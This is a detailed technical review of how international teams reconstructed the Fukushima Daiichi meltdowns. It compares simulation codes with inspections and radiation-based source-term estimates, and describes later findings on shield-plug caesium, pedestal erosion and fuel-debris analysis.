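Six months later, TEPCO inspected Unit 2 by pushing a 13-metre pipe with two cameras at its tip through a 12-centimetre opening in the containment (Japan Times, 2018). On the floor below the vessel, one camera showed the handle of a fuel assembly surrounded by sediment. TEPCO (2018) said the deposits on the pedestal floor were thought to be fuel debris. Camera images cannot show what the deposits are made of, but the handle could only have come from inside the vessel, so the vessel must have had a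 hole big enough for it to fall through.

Both vessels had therefore failed, which settled the main disagreement of phase 1.

The amount of debris that escaped was much less certain. At Unit 2, TEPCO's muon figures for the core and the bottom of the vessel add up to 180 to 210 tonnes, compared with about 210 tonnes before the accident. That leaves at most 30 tonnes missing, with an uncertainty of tens of tonnes. The IRSN's estimate of 16 tonnes in the pedestal fits this well, but the Japanese regulator's estimate of about 160 tonnes is hard to reconcile with it. The NEA acknowledges that the codes had difficulty reproducing so much material in the lower head. In many simulations, debris kept flowing out once the vessel had a hole.

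At Unit 3, by contrast, the NEA judged from the camera images that the true mass in the pedestal was probably closer to the higher estimates, four of which lay between 188 and 244 tonnes. This judgement is rough because the mass of a heap depends on how much of it is empty space and how much is steel.

### Concrete that should have kept eroding

The codes gave similar results for Unit 1, but those results were probably wrong. In almost all of the simulations, the melt was still eroding the concrete after 500 hours, however much water the analysts added on top. But inspections had found the pedestal standing, with its walls mostly intact, and the NEA concluded that the codes overestimate erosion, at least sideways into the walls.

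A standing pedestal does not show how deep the melt went into the floor or when it stopped. Some evidence also suggests that the debris stayed hot for a long time. Containment pressure rose again after about 270 hours, and several teams could reproduce this rise by assuming that more water had begun to reach the debris and boil.

Most teams assumed that the melt spread instantly across the pedestal floor or into its pits and then stayed there, a simplification that may have contributed to the error. Only Japan's IAE calculated how the melt flowed out of the pedestal onto the floor beyond. The same melt spread over twice the area would be half as deep and lose heat through twice the surface, so it should solidify sooner. The NEA notes that codes designed specifically for melt and concrete, such as the French TOLBIAC, did not predict the endless erosion.

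At Unit 2, four of the codes predicted long-lasting erosion of the concrete and the rest predicted none. The inspections supported the second group.

### Fission products inside the containment

The teams concentrated on caesium and iodine, which escape easily from hot fuel and cause much of the harm from an accident. Unit 1 contained about 154 kilograms of caesium and 12 kilograms of iodine. In most simulations of all three reactors, more than 80 per cent of each left the fuel soon after it began to break up.

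The amount of fission products that then reached the outside depended largely on their route. If steam carried them through a relief valve into the suppression chamber, the water there trapped most of them. If the steam leaked directly from the vessel into the dry well, the part of the containment around the vessel, it bypassed that water. The leaks that analysts had assumed to match the pressure therefore also affected the calculated release. At Unit 1, the share of caesium and iodine trapped in the water after 35 hours ranged from about 10 to 80 per cent.

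The teams could test these assumptions against readings from radiation monitors inside the containments. The monitors recorded dose rates, whereas the codes calculated masses, so the IAE devised a method of converting one into the other. The conversion was crude. For example, it left out tellurium, and including it would have roughly doubled the calculated dose.

In **Unit 2**, the radiation reading in the dry well began to rise about 75 hours after shutdown, climbing quickly from 10 to about 100 sieverts an hour. Fission products began to leave the fuel at about the same time in most of the simulations, which supports their timing of the meltdown. The reading rose again at about 95 hours, possibly because the vessel had failed. Three of the simulated failures occurred between 92 and 96 hours.

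In Unit 3, the radiation readings suggest that about 5 per cent of the caesium and iodine was in the dry well by 60 hours, mostly because it had leaked there directly from the vessel. Teams that assumed no such leak calculated far too little radiation, and those that assumed a large early leak calculated far too much. Unlike the two pressure readings at Unit 1, these measurements could distinguish between the teams' assumptions.

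### Working backwards from radiation readings

The codes also calculated how much radioactive material escaped from the plant. Nobody had measured the release itself, so the project compared these results with estimates calculated backwards from radiation readings in the surrounding area.

Errors in the modeled weather turn directly into errors in the estimated release. Suppose a monitor reads 10 microsieverts an hour from a passing cloud. If a wind model predicts that a release of 1 terabecquerel an hour would produce a reading of 2 at that spot, the estimated release is 5 terabecquerels an hour. But if the model has the wind slightly wrong and the correct reading per terabecquerel is 1, the actual release was 10.

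In practice, a monitor sees the remains of many earlier releases at once. Sogalla, Band and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Fukushima Source Term*, express this as a sum:

hₖ = Σⱼ cₖⱼ qⱼ

Here hₖ is the radiation from the cloud at time k, qⱼ is the release at an earlier time j, and cₖⱼ is the share of that release's effect that the wind carries to the monitor. The analyst takes h from the monitor and c from a weather model, then finds the releases q that best fit the readings.

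The Japanese estimate came from WSPEEDI, a system for modelling how radioactive material spreads through the atmosphere. Katata, Chino and colleagues (2015), in *Detailed source term estimation of the atmospheric release for the Fukushima Daiichi*, combined it with an ocean model. They used readings on land from 4 to more than 80 kilometres away, and seawater samples for the hours when the wind blew out to sea. They also used plant records of venting, explosions and pressure to help divide the accident into periods, and assumed a constant release rate within each. Where the modelled cloud missed the monitors, they sometimes corrected it by judgement, for example by rotating it.

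Sogalla and colleagues work at GRS, the German organisation for reactor safety research, and they deliberately ignored all information from the plant. They used 14 monitors on the site or within about a dozen kilometres of it, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They separated each reading into radiation from the passing cloud and radiation from material already on the ground. Soil samples showed which radioactive elements the ground contained.
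2. They used the increase in ground contamination as each cloud passed, together with rainfall records, to estimate how much radioactive material had been in the air.
3. They modelled the wind and calculated the releases that best explained the cloud radiation at each monitor, then averaged the results, giving more weight to monitors directly in the cloud's path.

Workers took the first soil samples on 21 March. By then, any iodine-132 released in the first days had decayed, since half of it decays in just over two hours. But after the large peaks of 14 to 16 March, radiation at the main gate had fallen faster than the elements in the samples could explain. Adding iodine-132 to the calculation accounted for the faster fall. Without it, the team would have overestimated the releases of other fission products by a factor of three.

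Matching two of the peaks required more iodine-132 than the damaged cores should have contained. Sogalla and colleagues think some additional process probably produced the excess, and raise the possibility that the chain reaction briefly restarted in Unit 2. The evidence for a restart is weak, because they chose the amount of iodine-132 to fit the readings, and the excess could also reflect other errors in the calculation.

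### Why the agreement counts

The two methods' release rates for caesium-137 agreed very closely during the hours both covered. Their accumulated totals were almost identical by the afternoon of 16 March.

This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two severe accident codes fitted to the same pressure record. The Japanese team did not use the on-site monitors, which were central to the German method. The two teams also used different atmospheric models and weather data. Most importantly, the German team worked out the release times from radiation measurements alone, and these times matched periods that the Japanese team had defined partly from plant records, so an error in those records could not have misled both teams.

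The agreement covers only part of the accident, however. The German method could not detect releases when the wind blew out to sea, and it covered about half of the early phase and about three-quarters of the period with the largest peaks. After two weeks its total for caesium was about 45 per cent of the Japanese total. The NEA then filled the gaps with Japanese values. The combined total differs from the original Japanese total by less than 1 per cent, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because much of the combined estimate is the Japanese estimate.

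The next table gives the release of caesium-137 in petabecquerels (PBq). One petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ radioactive decays a second.

| Estimate | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAE, Japan | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Sandia, United States | 2.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | 18.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 35.5 |
| IRSN, France | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
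| Backwards, German with gaps filled | 0.8 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Backwards, Japanese | – | – | – | 14.5 |

The codes' totals differ by a factor of eight, and their results differ even more on which reactor was responsible. The IRSN attributes nearly all of the release to Unit 3. The IAE calculates almost no release from Unit 2, which the NEA attributes to a flaw in the model of the reactor building. The backwards estimates are also an imperfect standard for the individual reactors, because the German team could only divide its total roughly, by assuming that each reactor stopped releasing when the next one failed.

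The codes also left out the flow of gas from Unit 3 to Unit 4 through shared pipes. TEPCO calculated that 20 to 35 per cent of the gas vented from Unit 3 may have entered Unit 4's building this way. That building exploded about 19 hours after Unit 3's. Some fission products would have stuck to the pipes and the building, so the real release from Unit 3 was probably somewhat smaller than a simulation without this route would give.

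### A good source term with the wrong fallout map

Sandia also tested the source terms by feeding them into HYSPLIT, an American model of how material travels through the air, to calculate where the caesium-137 would have landed. It then compared the results with the contamination measured on the ground. The most obvious feature of the measured pattern is a heavily contaminated strip running north-west from the plant.

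The source terms from Sandia, the IRSN and the Korean team all produced a strip of caesium fallout to the north-west and another to the south along the coast, where surveys had not found such high levels on land. With the IAE's source term, the caesium fell mostly into the sea. The combined German and Japanese source term, which should have been the most accurate, produced neither strip clearly.

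The NEA has no firm explanation for this, but the weather data are the most likely cause. Sandia tried several sets of weather data in HYSPLIT and got significantly different maps. The German team had used another set, mostly wind measurements from the plant and a nearby station. In a backwards estimate, the estimated releases partly compensate for errors in the wind data. Combining those releases with different wind data removes this compensation and can put a large release in an hour when the modelled wind blows the wrong way. The Japanese team found that the worst contamination came from a complicated interaction of rain, wind and changing release rates on 15 and 16 March, so even small errors in timing could matter.

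HYSPLIT itself is probably not the cause. Katata and colleagues ran their own source term through it and two other models, and the results agreed well with the caesium measured in eastern Japan. The NEA recommends that future work use the same weather data, rainfall and deposition rates for both the forward and backward calculations.

The maps are also a poor test of how much each reactor released. The three source terms that produced the north-western strip totalled about two to three times the backwards estimates.

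### The user effect

The "user effect" is the variation in results that comes from analysts' own choices, such as how to divide up the core or where to assume leaks open. The NEA considers it a major obstacle to consistent results.

Five teams simulated Unit 2 with versions of MELCOR. The vessel failed after 83, 86, 105 and 441 hours in four of their simulations, and never failed in the Finnish one. The four teams that used four other codes got 92, 93, 95 and 129 hours. The MELCOR results varied much more than the results from the four other codes.

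The teams ran different versions of MELCOR, so not all of this difference comes from the analysts' judgement. To measure the user effect properly, several analysts would have to run the same version with the same boundary conditions. In phase 2 the teams instead varied the water injection widely to match the measurements.

Some of the choices directly determined the result. Sandia's analysts specified when the Unit 3 vessel failed, so their figure of 58 hours is an assumption rather than a prediction.

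### Better knowledge or shared answers

The NEA reports that the teams' results were closer together in phase 2 and regards them as much more robust. It attributes this to growing experience with boiling water reactors and to the chance to compare codes and learn from each other. But the participants had also seen one another's results at the workshops, and TEPCO's inspections had guided their choice of scenario, so the results could have moved closer together without the teams understanding the accident any better.

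The clearest change was in whether the simulated vessels failed. Five teams simulated Unit 2 in both phases, and the three whose simulations kept the vessel intact in phase 1 all had it fail in phase 2. The Swiss team made the same change for Unit 3. All four changes brought the simulations closer to what the cameras showed.

The teams' estimates converged much less on questions the inspections had not answered. Estimates of the debris in the pedestal still differed by a factor of ten at Unit 2 and almost twelve at Unit 3. Estimates of the share of Unit 2's caesium that escaped ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Even at Unit 1, where the teams had already agreed on the outcome, the estimated failure times spanned about 10 hours in phase 2, compared with 12 in phase 1.

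This pattern suggests that the teams' results converged mainly because the teams had learned some of the answers. A reconstruction should take account of new facts, so this is still progress, but it is not evidence that the codes would predict the next accident better. The erosion at Unit 1 shows the risk of relying on agreement at all, because nearly all the codes agreed there.

One piece of contrary evidence comes from Unit 3. Before the submersible entered, TEPCO (2017) had estimated from analysis that some melted fuel had fallen into the pedestal, and the cameras confirmed it. If every team had submitted its predictions before each inspection, the project could have shown how much the codes had improved.

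### Changes to accident guidelines

Nuclear plants have guidelines that tell operators what to do once a core has begun to melt. The NEA states that the Electric Power Research Institute and the associations of American reactor owners used the project's findings to improve these guidelines and the training that goes with them. It describes several lessons:

- **Adding water.** Guidelines for American boiling water reactors now cover how to add water to protect the containment after the core is damaged, and how to manage the amount. According to the NEA, the evidence from Fukushima and the benchmark provided the technical basis.
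- **Recognising a failed vessel.** The guidelines rely on certain signs that the vessel has failed. These may mislead operators, because much of the debris can stay in the vessel after the first hole opens, as it apparently did at Unit 2.
- **Where to inject water.** Debris may collect on the steel structures just below the vessel. Water injected only into the dry well might not reach it, so this option needs further study.
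- **Venting early.** Operators may be able to prevent a larger release later by venting the containment before many fission products have built up in it.

The NEA also concludes that melt is less likely to burn through the containment's steel liner soon after the vessel fails. The simulations give this only limited support. To explain the falling pressure in Unit 1 after about 50 hours, five teams assumed that melt had eroded the concrete as far as the liner, and they used the same erosion models that were in doubt because the pedestal was still standing.

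The NEA clearly describes only the first lesson as a change in practice. The others are mostly warnings or ideas that engineers were still considering. The project's influence is also hard to separate from that of the accident, which would have led the industry to review its guidelines anyway. The Electric Power Research Institute took part in the benchmark, so it was well placed to apply the findings, but the NEA does not show what the simulations contributed by comparing examples of the guidelines before and after the change.

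## New evidence from inside the Fukushima reactors since 2018

When the second benchmark ended in March 2018, direct evidence from inside the reactors consisted mostly of muon images and a few camera inspections. The clean-up has since let people and robots reach more of the buildings. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began a second phase of its accident investigation in September 2019, according to Yasui's *Ceaseless Quest for Safety Improvement after TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Accidents*. The NRA and TEPCO then found several things that the reconstructions had not predicted.

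### ARC-F, 2019–2021

ARC-F started in January 2019 with a budget of 495,000 euros. Its members were Sweden and the eleven countries of the second benchmark. Pellegrini (2023), in *Main Outputs from the OECD/NEA ARC-F Project*, counts 22 signatories. They wanted to settle the main questions left over from the benchmark, gather public data from the site and plan a further project.

The analysts refined their models of the plant, which then matched the measured pressures and temperatures better. According to the NEA, they found that the progress of core damage depended heavily on how each code modelled the reactions between core materials. They also concluded that fission products can become airborne again after settling on a surface, and that this needs more research. Backward calculations from radiation readings identified individual releases better than before. The fallout maps still changed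 with the choice of weather data, as in the second benchmark.

The NEA expected to finish the project's final report by the end of 2022. *Summary Report of the Workshop on Future Research for Accident Management Enhancement* (Farmer, Fuketa and colleagues, October 2025) still listed the final report as forthcoming. Most of the public detail therefore comes from papers by the participants.

### From the reactor to foreign analysts

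ARC-F built two databases for its members, one of documents and one of samples taken from the plant. Both contained only public information from the websites of Japanese organisations. Foreign analysts could in principle have found it themselves, but much of it is in Japanese and scattered across many reports.

FACE followed in July 2022, with a budget of 717,175 euros and three tasks. In one, Japanese organisations collect information from the plant investigations and pass it to the other members. In another, the members use this information to revise their accounts of the melting, the fission products and the hydrogen explosions. The NEA also wanted this task to quantify how much the results depend on the uncertain inputs that the benchmark teams had adjusted to fit the measurements, such as the flow of water from the fire engines and the leaks from the containments. The third task is to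 analyse debris.

Members heard about new inspections mainly at meetings. The NEA reports that Japanese partners presented findings from Units 1 and 2 in Cologne in January 2024. At the seventh meeting, in Milan in November 2025, TEPCO's Shinya Mizokami reported on the latest inspections and plans for the coming years (Politecnico di Milano's *The Department of Energy hosts the 7th Programme Review Meeting*).

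Researchers also shared findings outside the NEA. In 2022 TEPCO's underwater robot filmed damage to the pedestal of Unit 1, and the NRA studied the images. On 17 November that year, the NRA's Masaya Yasui asked an American expert panel in Washington about them. At the same two-day meeting, Mitch Farmer of Argonne National Laboratory offered some answers, based on earlier experiments and new calculations. His slides (Farmer 2022, in *Core Debris Location Evaluations*) then became a reference document for the NRA's accident analysis committee. The US Department of Energy paid for the American laboratories' part in this work.

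### Caesium in the concrete lids

Above each containment is a shield plug, a lid made of three layers of reinforced concrete, each 60 centimetres thick and more than 11 metres across. Workers cleaned the floor around the plug of Unit 2, but the radiation above the plug stayed high. The surface of the plug was no more contaminated than the floor next to it, and the space below the plug was not radioactive enough to explain the readings through so much concrete. The NRA concluded that the source was in the gap between the plug's top and middle layers.

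The NRA's *Investigation and analysis of TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accidents*, a set of posters from November 2022, explains how the regulator estimated the amount. At Unit 2, TEPCO had measured 79 to 148 millisieverts an hour at a height of 1.5 metres. Radiation transport calculations showed that about 70 petabecquerels of caesium-137 in the gap would produce such readings. Measurements with a lead-shielded detector closer to the plug gave a lower figure, more than 20 to 40 petabecquerels. The regulator settled on "tens" of petabecquerels.

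At Unit 3, a crane held a shielded spectrometer over the plug. About 5 millimetres of the surface had already gone, so the gamma rays it detected probably came from below. They implied an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁰ becquerels per square centimetre. The plug has an area of about 1.1 million square centimetres, so

2.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ becquerels, or 30 petabecquerels

This assumes that the caesium is spread evenly over the plug, which nobody has checked. The next table compares the plugs with the total release and with two pipes that operators used, or tried to use, for venting.

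| Location | Caesium-137 (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|
| Unit 2 shield plug | Tens |
| Unit 3 shield plug | About 30 |
| Released to the environment by all the reactors | 15–20 |
| Unit 2 vent pipe | 0.018 |
| Unit 1 vent pipe | 0.0001 |

The plug of Unit 3 alone therefore holds more caesium than all the reactors released. Yasui suggests that the deposits may help explain why the release was relatively small. They may also help explain why some of the codes in the second benchmark overestimated it. A simulation that models caesium leaking through the containment head, but not settling on the cold concrete above, will overestimate how much escapes outdoors.

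The NRA now thinks that the caesium leaked mainly through the joints between the plug's three sections, rather than around the plug's outer edge, as investigators had assumed. In October 2021, a remotely operated machine measured the dose rate 3 centimetres above the Unit 2 plug at 64 points. The readings ranged from about 13 to 560 millisieverts an hour and were highest along the joints. A laser scan that December showed that the plug's centre had sunk by up to 6 centimetres.

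The dose map does not prove this, because a joint is also a gap in the shielding. Radiation from caesium lower down would be stronger there even if the caesium had arrived by another route. The scan makes an open joint more plausible but does not show when the sagging happened.

The Unit 1 plug is much less contaminated, presumably because it had been knocked out of place, according to Claims Journal's *Newly Found Fukushima Plant Contamination May Delay Cleanup* (2021). One ARC-F analysis found that hydrogen probably burned early in the space directly under the plug, which may have displaced it.

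### Backflow and explosions

Operators managed to vent the containment of Unit 1 but not that of Unit 2, yet the Unit 2 vent pipe contains more than 100 times as much caesium as the Unit 1 pipe. The two pipes lead to the same stack. The NRA simulated the venting of Unit 1 with a flow code, assuming that 456 kilograms of steam carried 130 terabecquerels of caesium-137 out of the suppression chamber. In the simulation, some of the gas flowed backwards into both reactor buildings, and steam condensed in the pipes on the way. The simulated water collected in the same stretches of pipe that are most contaminated at the plant. This is a good test of the explanation because the analysts had measured the contamination separately.

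ARC-F and the NRA also investigated the hydrogen explosions. The NRA examined television footage of the Unit 3 explosion frame by frame. The flames were orange and lasted relatively long, and black smoke rose with the fragments. Pure hydrogen burns with an almost invisible flame, so the investigators suspected that other gases had burned with it. JAEA heated cables and other equipment of the kind used in the containment, and at 400 to 500 °C they gave off toluene, which is flammable. ARC-F's analysts also thought that gases from organic materials could explain the colour of the flames. However, JAEA ran its tests in nitrogen, whereas the containment was full of steam. Burning dust could also have coloured the flames.

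Investigators found broken ceiling beams on the third floor of Unit 3, which suggests that gas exploded on the fourth floor as well as at the top of the building. In September 2022 the NRA made protecting the reactor building from hydrogen an explicit purpose of venting.

Yasui also describes new explanations for events that the benchmark teams had taken from the plant's records. Venting succeeded at Unit 3 because an automatic system for lowering the reactor pressure started unexpectedly. At Unit 2, the loss of battery power may have disabled the safety logic that would normally have stopped the steam-driven pump, which could be one reason the pump ran for so long. The simulations already included the equipment's behaviour as an input, so these explanations matter more for designers and operators than for the calculated meltdowns.

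### Bare steel in the Unit 1 pedestal

TEPCO's robot found that the Unit 1 pedestal had lost concrete, although early inspections had suggested that it was mostly intact. In spring 2022 the robot filmed the pedestal's doorway. The concrete on both sides was missing up to a height of about 1 metre, just below a shelf of solidified material, but the steel reinforcing bars were still there. Nearby pipes showed little damage.

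Images from a robot sent inside the reactor pedestal in late March 2023 showed concrete missing from the floor up to a height of about 1 metre around more than half of the inner wall, and TEPCO thought the damage might extend all the way round (Asia News Network, 2023). The images raised concerns about whether the pedestal could withstand another large earthquake (Carrier Management, 2023).

Concrete of this kind melts at a lower temperature than steel, but the difference is only a few hundred degrees, and melted fuel can be far hotter than either. Farmer's explanation comes from experiments in which melted reactor materials attacked concrete:

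1. Gas from the decomposing concrete makes the melt swell, and a crust forms on top and sticks to the walls.
2. As the flow of gas weakens, the melt sinks and leaves the crust hanging. The concrete also shrinks when it melts. For every 10 centimetres of erosion straight down, the surface drops by about 1.1 centimetres.
3. The melt radiates heat across the gap and destroys the exposed concrete. The crust shields the wall above it, so the damage stops at the height of the crust.
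4. The surface of the melt stays below about 1,200 °C, so the steel bars do not melt.

One experiment, in a concrete cavity 50 centimetres square, ran for six hours without water. The walls eroded above the melt's final level, and about 3 centimetres of concrete powder lay on top of the debris. The melt would have absorbed this powder on contact, so Farmer attributes the powder to radiated heat. Radiated heat might also explain the white powder that the robot had filmed in Unit 1.

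Farmer then simulated 14 days in the doorway, the first 11 without water, starting with melt 30 centimetres deep. The crust stuck to the walls three times and broke twice. Just before water arrived, the gap under the crust was about 34 centimetres high, and the debris surface had stayed cool enough for the bars to survive.

The match with the images is encouraging, but Farmer knew what he had to explain before he did the calculations. He calls them a first look, and the code sometimes failed to reach a proper solution. Strength tests also suggested that crusts would stay suspended for long only in narrow places, such as the doorway. Four months later, the robot found the same kind of damage inside the pedestal, a much wider space that he had not simulated.

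There are other explanations. The NRA's accident analysis committee compared several ways in which the porous deposits in Unit 1 could have formed. It gave the same grade to gas bubbles in a melt, which would require great heat, and to hot water acting on glassy material, which can happen at about 200 °C. The committee has also considered whether the concrete dissolved in water. Concrete can also weaken well below its melting point. It loses most of the water bound in its cement between 400 and 700 °C, according to *Inside the Primary Containment Vessel of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. JAEA (2025) heated concrete in a pilot study to learn why the concrete in Unit 1 collapsed and left the reinforcing bars standing.

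### Why the codes agreed on too much erosion

ARC-F had tried to find out why the codes overestimated the erosion. *Analysis of the Long-Term Interaction Between Molten Core and Dry Concrete* (Pellegrini, Journeau and colleagues, 2024) reports an exercise in which every team started from the same inputs, unlike in the second benchmark. Six teams used four codes to simulate 19.5 tonnes of debris in one of the two pits in the pedestal floor. The simulation ran from 12.5 to 270 hours after shutdown, with no water.

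In most of the codes, the speed of erosion followed from a simple relation:

v = h × (T_melt − T_c) / (ρ × E)

Here h measures how easily heat passes from the melt to the concrete, T_c is the temperature at which the concrete starts to erode, ρ is its density and E is the energy needed to heat and break down a kilogram of it. The teams agreed on 1,268 °C for T_c, 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre for ρ and 1.78 megajoules per kilogram for E. If h is 100 watts per square metre per degree, which is within the range the codes used, and the melt is only 10 degrees hotter than T_c, the heat flow is 1,000 watts per square metre and the concrete erodes by about 2 centimetres a day. Erosion stops only if the melt cools to T_c, which did not happen in any of the simulations.

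The results agreed much better than before. Most of the codes calculated that the melt would erode about 2 metres outwards from the pit by 270 hours, after which the pedestal could not have held up the reactor. The French code TOLBIAC, an exception in the second benchmark, now also predicted continuing erosion. In the earlier work, TOLBIAC had also been the only code in which added water made much difference, and this exercise had no water.

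The agreed inputs made this outcome almost inevitable. The teams had fixed the heat leaving the top of the melt at less than the decay heat throughout, and they assumed that the surrounding concrete conducted no heat away. The remaining heat could only erode the concrete, whichever code did the calculation, so the codes' agreement did not support the prediction. The exercise did show that much of the earlier disagreement came from the teams' different scenarios, and that the way a code models the crust hardly affects the total erosion.

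Pellegrini and colleagues suspect three of the inputs. The debris may have produced less heat than they assumed, because more fission products had boiled off. The concrete may break down at a higher temperature, so the melt would stay hotter and lose more heat from its surface. Or the surrounding concrete may have absorbed a significant amount of heat. A rough calculation supports the third possibility. With typical properties for concrete, a wall whose surface has been at 1,268 °C for ten days still absorbs about 1,000 watts per square metre, as much as the melt supplied in the example above. No experiment has run for as long as the melt stayed hot at Fukushima, so the models had never been tested over such a long period.

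FACE took over all three questions. By September 2024 its members were measuring the composition and thermal properties of a concrete sample from Unit 1, according to the NEA's *Experts discuss advances in investigations and analyses of the Fukushima Daiichi accident*. At the meeting described there, Japanese partners also presented results from drone flights inside a containment. The NEA says the recent inspections have reduced uncertainty about the accident, but its account gives no measurements from the drones.

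### Questions still open

The FRAME workshop, held at Argonne straight after that meeting, brought together 110 people from 15 countries. They included regulators and plant operators as well as the researchers who had done the analyses. Farmer and colleagues list what the speakers considered unresolved:

- how and when a reactor vessel fails if its core has run dry
- how the many tubes through the bottom of a boiling water reactor affect the failure and the flow of melt
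- how far the melt spread and what destroyed the concrete
- how much combustible gas formed and where it went
- how the containments failed and where they leaked
- how fission products move over the long term, in gas and in water

Most of these questions were already open in 2018. The Three Mile Island vessel provides little evidence on the first two, because its lower head was full of water and melt did not get through its tubes. The inspections have narrowed the third and fifth questions considerably, but they show only where the damage is and not when it happened. The panel at the workshop also noted that the industry had been slow to adopt the improved accident codes.

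One possible measurement would address how well water cools debris, a question that Three Mile Island had also left open. Video from Unit 2 shows injected water sinking through 50 to 70 centimetres of debris. Farmer proposed increasing the flow in steps until water collects on top. The flow at that point, Q, would give the permeability of the debris:

κ = μLQ / (ρgΔHA)

In this equation μ is the viscosity of water, ρ its density, g the acceleration due to gravity, L the depth of the debris, A its area and ΔH the difference in water level that drives the flow. Analysts could use the permeability to estimate how much heat the debris can produce before it dries out. Experiments normally have to use small artificial samples for this.

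The FACE meeting in Daejeon, South Korea, in May 2025 began with the results of the FRAME workshop. According to the NEA, about 90 experts then discussed the hydrogen explosions, the release of iodine and the behaviour of melt outside the vessel. The NEA reports progress on reducing the uncertainties but does not claim that any of these questions is resolved.

In June 2026 the NEA and two Japanese bodies held a larger workshop in Futaba, a town next to the plant. Much of the town is still off limits. About 200 people attended, including local officials. According to NEA's *Reflecting on lessons learnt 15 years after the Fukushima Daiichi accident*, participants agreed that decommissioning was still at an early stage and that knowledge from the site was "only beginning to accumulate". They also worried that the lessons of the accident would fade, and that future specialists would inherit the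 data without the reasoning behind past decisions.

### The end of FACE

FACE was due to end in July 2026. The speakers at the FRAME workshop wanted research on the accident to continue after that, because most of the fuel is still in the reactors. No successor appears to have been announced, and FACE does not yet seem to have published a final report. TCOFF-2 continues until 2027 but does not replace FACE's accident analysis or its sharing of inspection data. TEPCO will keep inspecting the reactors, but without a new project, foreign analysts would have to rely on public documents and direct contacts such as the one between the NRA and Argonne.

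## Analysing melted fuel from Fukushima

Inspections and simulations give a rough idea of where the fuel went, but only laboratory work on debris can show what it turned into. The first sample of Fukushima fuel debris to reach a laboratory came from Unit 2 and arrived in November 2024. By then the NEA's members had been preparing for about seven years.

### What a piece of debris can reveal

The crystals and chemical composition of debris depend on how it formed, so analysts can work backwards from them.

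| Question | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How hot did it get? | Electron microscopy and X-ray diffraction, which identify crystals | The lowest temperature at which such a mixture melts |
| How fast did it cool? | Electron microscopy | The size of the crystals, which grow larger and separate more fully in slow cooling |
| How much steel or concrete did it pick up? | Dissolving a fragment and measuring the elements in the solution | Iron, chromium and nickel from steel; silicon and calcium from concrete |
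| Could it restart a chain reaction? | Mass spectrometry, which separates isotopes by weight | The amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium, and of gadolinium and boron, which absorb neutrons |
| Did it react with steam? | Intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator | How far the uranium and iron have oxidised |
| How easily will it break? | X-ray scans and hardness tests | Pores and hard lumps |

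To judge whether a chain reaction is possible, analysts have to combine the isotope figures from samples with estimates of how the debris is arranged in the reactor. A chain reaction depends on the isotopes present and also requires enough fuel in one place, in a suitable shape, with water to slow the neutrons.

Some of the methods use up the material, so the laboratories began with photographs, radiation readings and X-ray scans, which leave the piece intact. According to JAEA and TEPCO's follow-up report, *Analysis results of the first fuel debris sample* (November 2025), they used the results to plan which parts to study under the microscope and which to dissolve.

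### Preparing without samples

In PreADES, JAEA and 14 other organisations worked out what the debris would probably be like and what to measure first. They compiled tables of expected properties, drawing on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, melting experiments and their own judgement, and linked each property to a practical use. For example, hardness affects the choice of grinding tool. Porosity affects how much water stays in stored debris, and radiation can split that water and produce hydrogen.

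These tables were only a rough guide. The NEA acknowledges that the Fukushima reactors contained different materials from the other two and melted in different ways, so large uncertainties remained about the debris in all three units.

The members also ranked possible analyses by their value to the clean-up, their cost and their timing. They considered the need to prevent a chain reaction, contain radioactive dust, protect workers and keep the debris cool. The highest priorities for preventing a chain reaction included measuring the proportions of uranium and plutonium isotopes, the amount of gadolinium-157 and how evenly all of these were mixed.

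Rare earth elements form in fuel as it is used, so analysts can measure them to estimate how much fuel a piece of debris contains. Earlier work on core samples from Three Mile Island suggested that this method could mislead, because the rare earths in those samples were more closely associated with zirconium than with uranium. The NEA's report concludes that a sample should still give a reasonable estimate if it is large enough to include both uranium-rich and zirconium-rich crystals.

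PreADES also found 19 facilities in eight countries that could handle such radioactive material. Six were in the United States, five in Japan and three in France, with one each in Canada, Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. The project worked through a single test case, on what isotope measurements could contribute to safe retrieval and storage, but did not finish a plan for using the facilities. The NEA says a practical plan needs more work. It expected international projects on real debris to start in the mid-2020s at the earliest.

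### Which part solidifies first

Analysts can infer a temperature from crystals only if they know which crystals form from a given melt. The NEA says the first phase of TCOFF set up a framework for exchanging this kind of information, including experimental data, thermodynamic models and calculation tools.

One product of such data is the phase diagram, a chart of which solids and liquids exist at each temperature and composition. To interpret the first Unit 2 sample, JAEA and TEPCO used a diagram for mixtures of uranium dioxide and iron oxide, calculated from TAF-ID, a database that the NEA runs as a separate project. They simplified the sample to fit it, counting all the zirconium as uranium and all the chromium and nickel as iron. On that basis, iron oxide made up roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the melt. The diagram gives the following sequence as the melt cools:

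1. Above a limit of between about 1,900 and 2,400 °C, everything is liquid. The more iron oxide the melt contains, the lower the limit.
2. Below the limit, crystals of uranium oxide form with a little iron in them. They remove uranium from the liquid, which becomes richer in iron and therefore stays liquid at lower temperatures.
3. At about 1,350 °C, the remaining liquid solidifies and iron oxide forms.

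A simple balance gives the share of the material that is still liquid at any point between the second and third steps. If x₀ is the share of iron oxide in the whole melt, x_S its share in the crystals, x_L its share in the liquid and f the liquid fraction, then

x₀ = f x_L + (1 − f) x_S

and so

f = (x₀ − x_S) / (x_L − x_S)

Suppose, with invented figures, that at some temperature the crystals contain 5 per cent iron oxide and the liquid 80 per cent. A mixture that is half iron oxide overall is (50 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 60 per cent liquid. A mixture with 70 per cent iron oxide is 87 per cent liquid at the same temperature, so it would flow more easily. Steel that melts and oxidises on the way down can therefore keep the debris moving at temperatures far below the melting point of the fuel.

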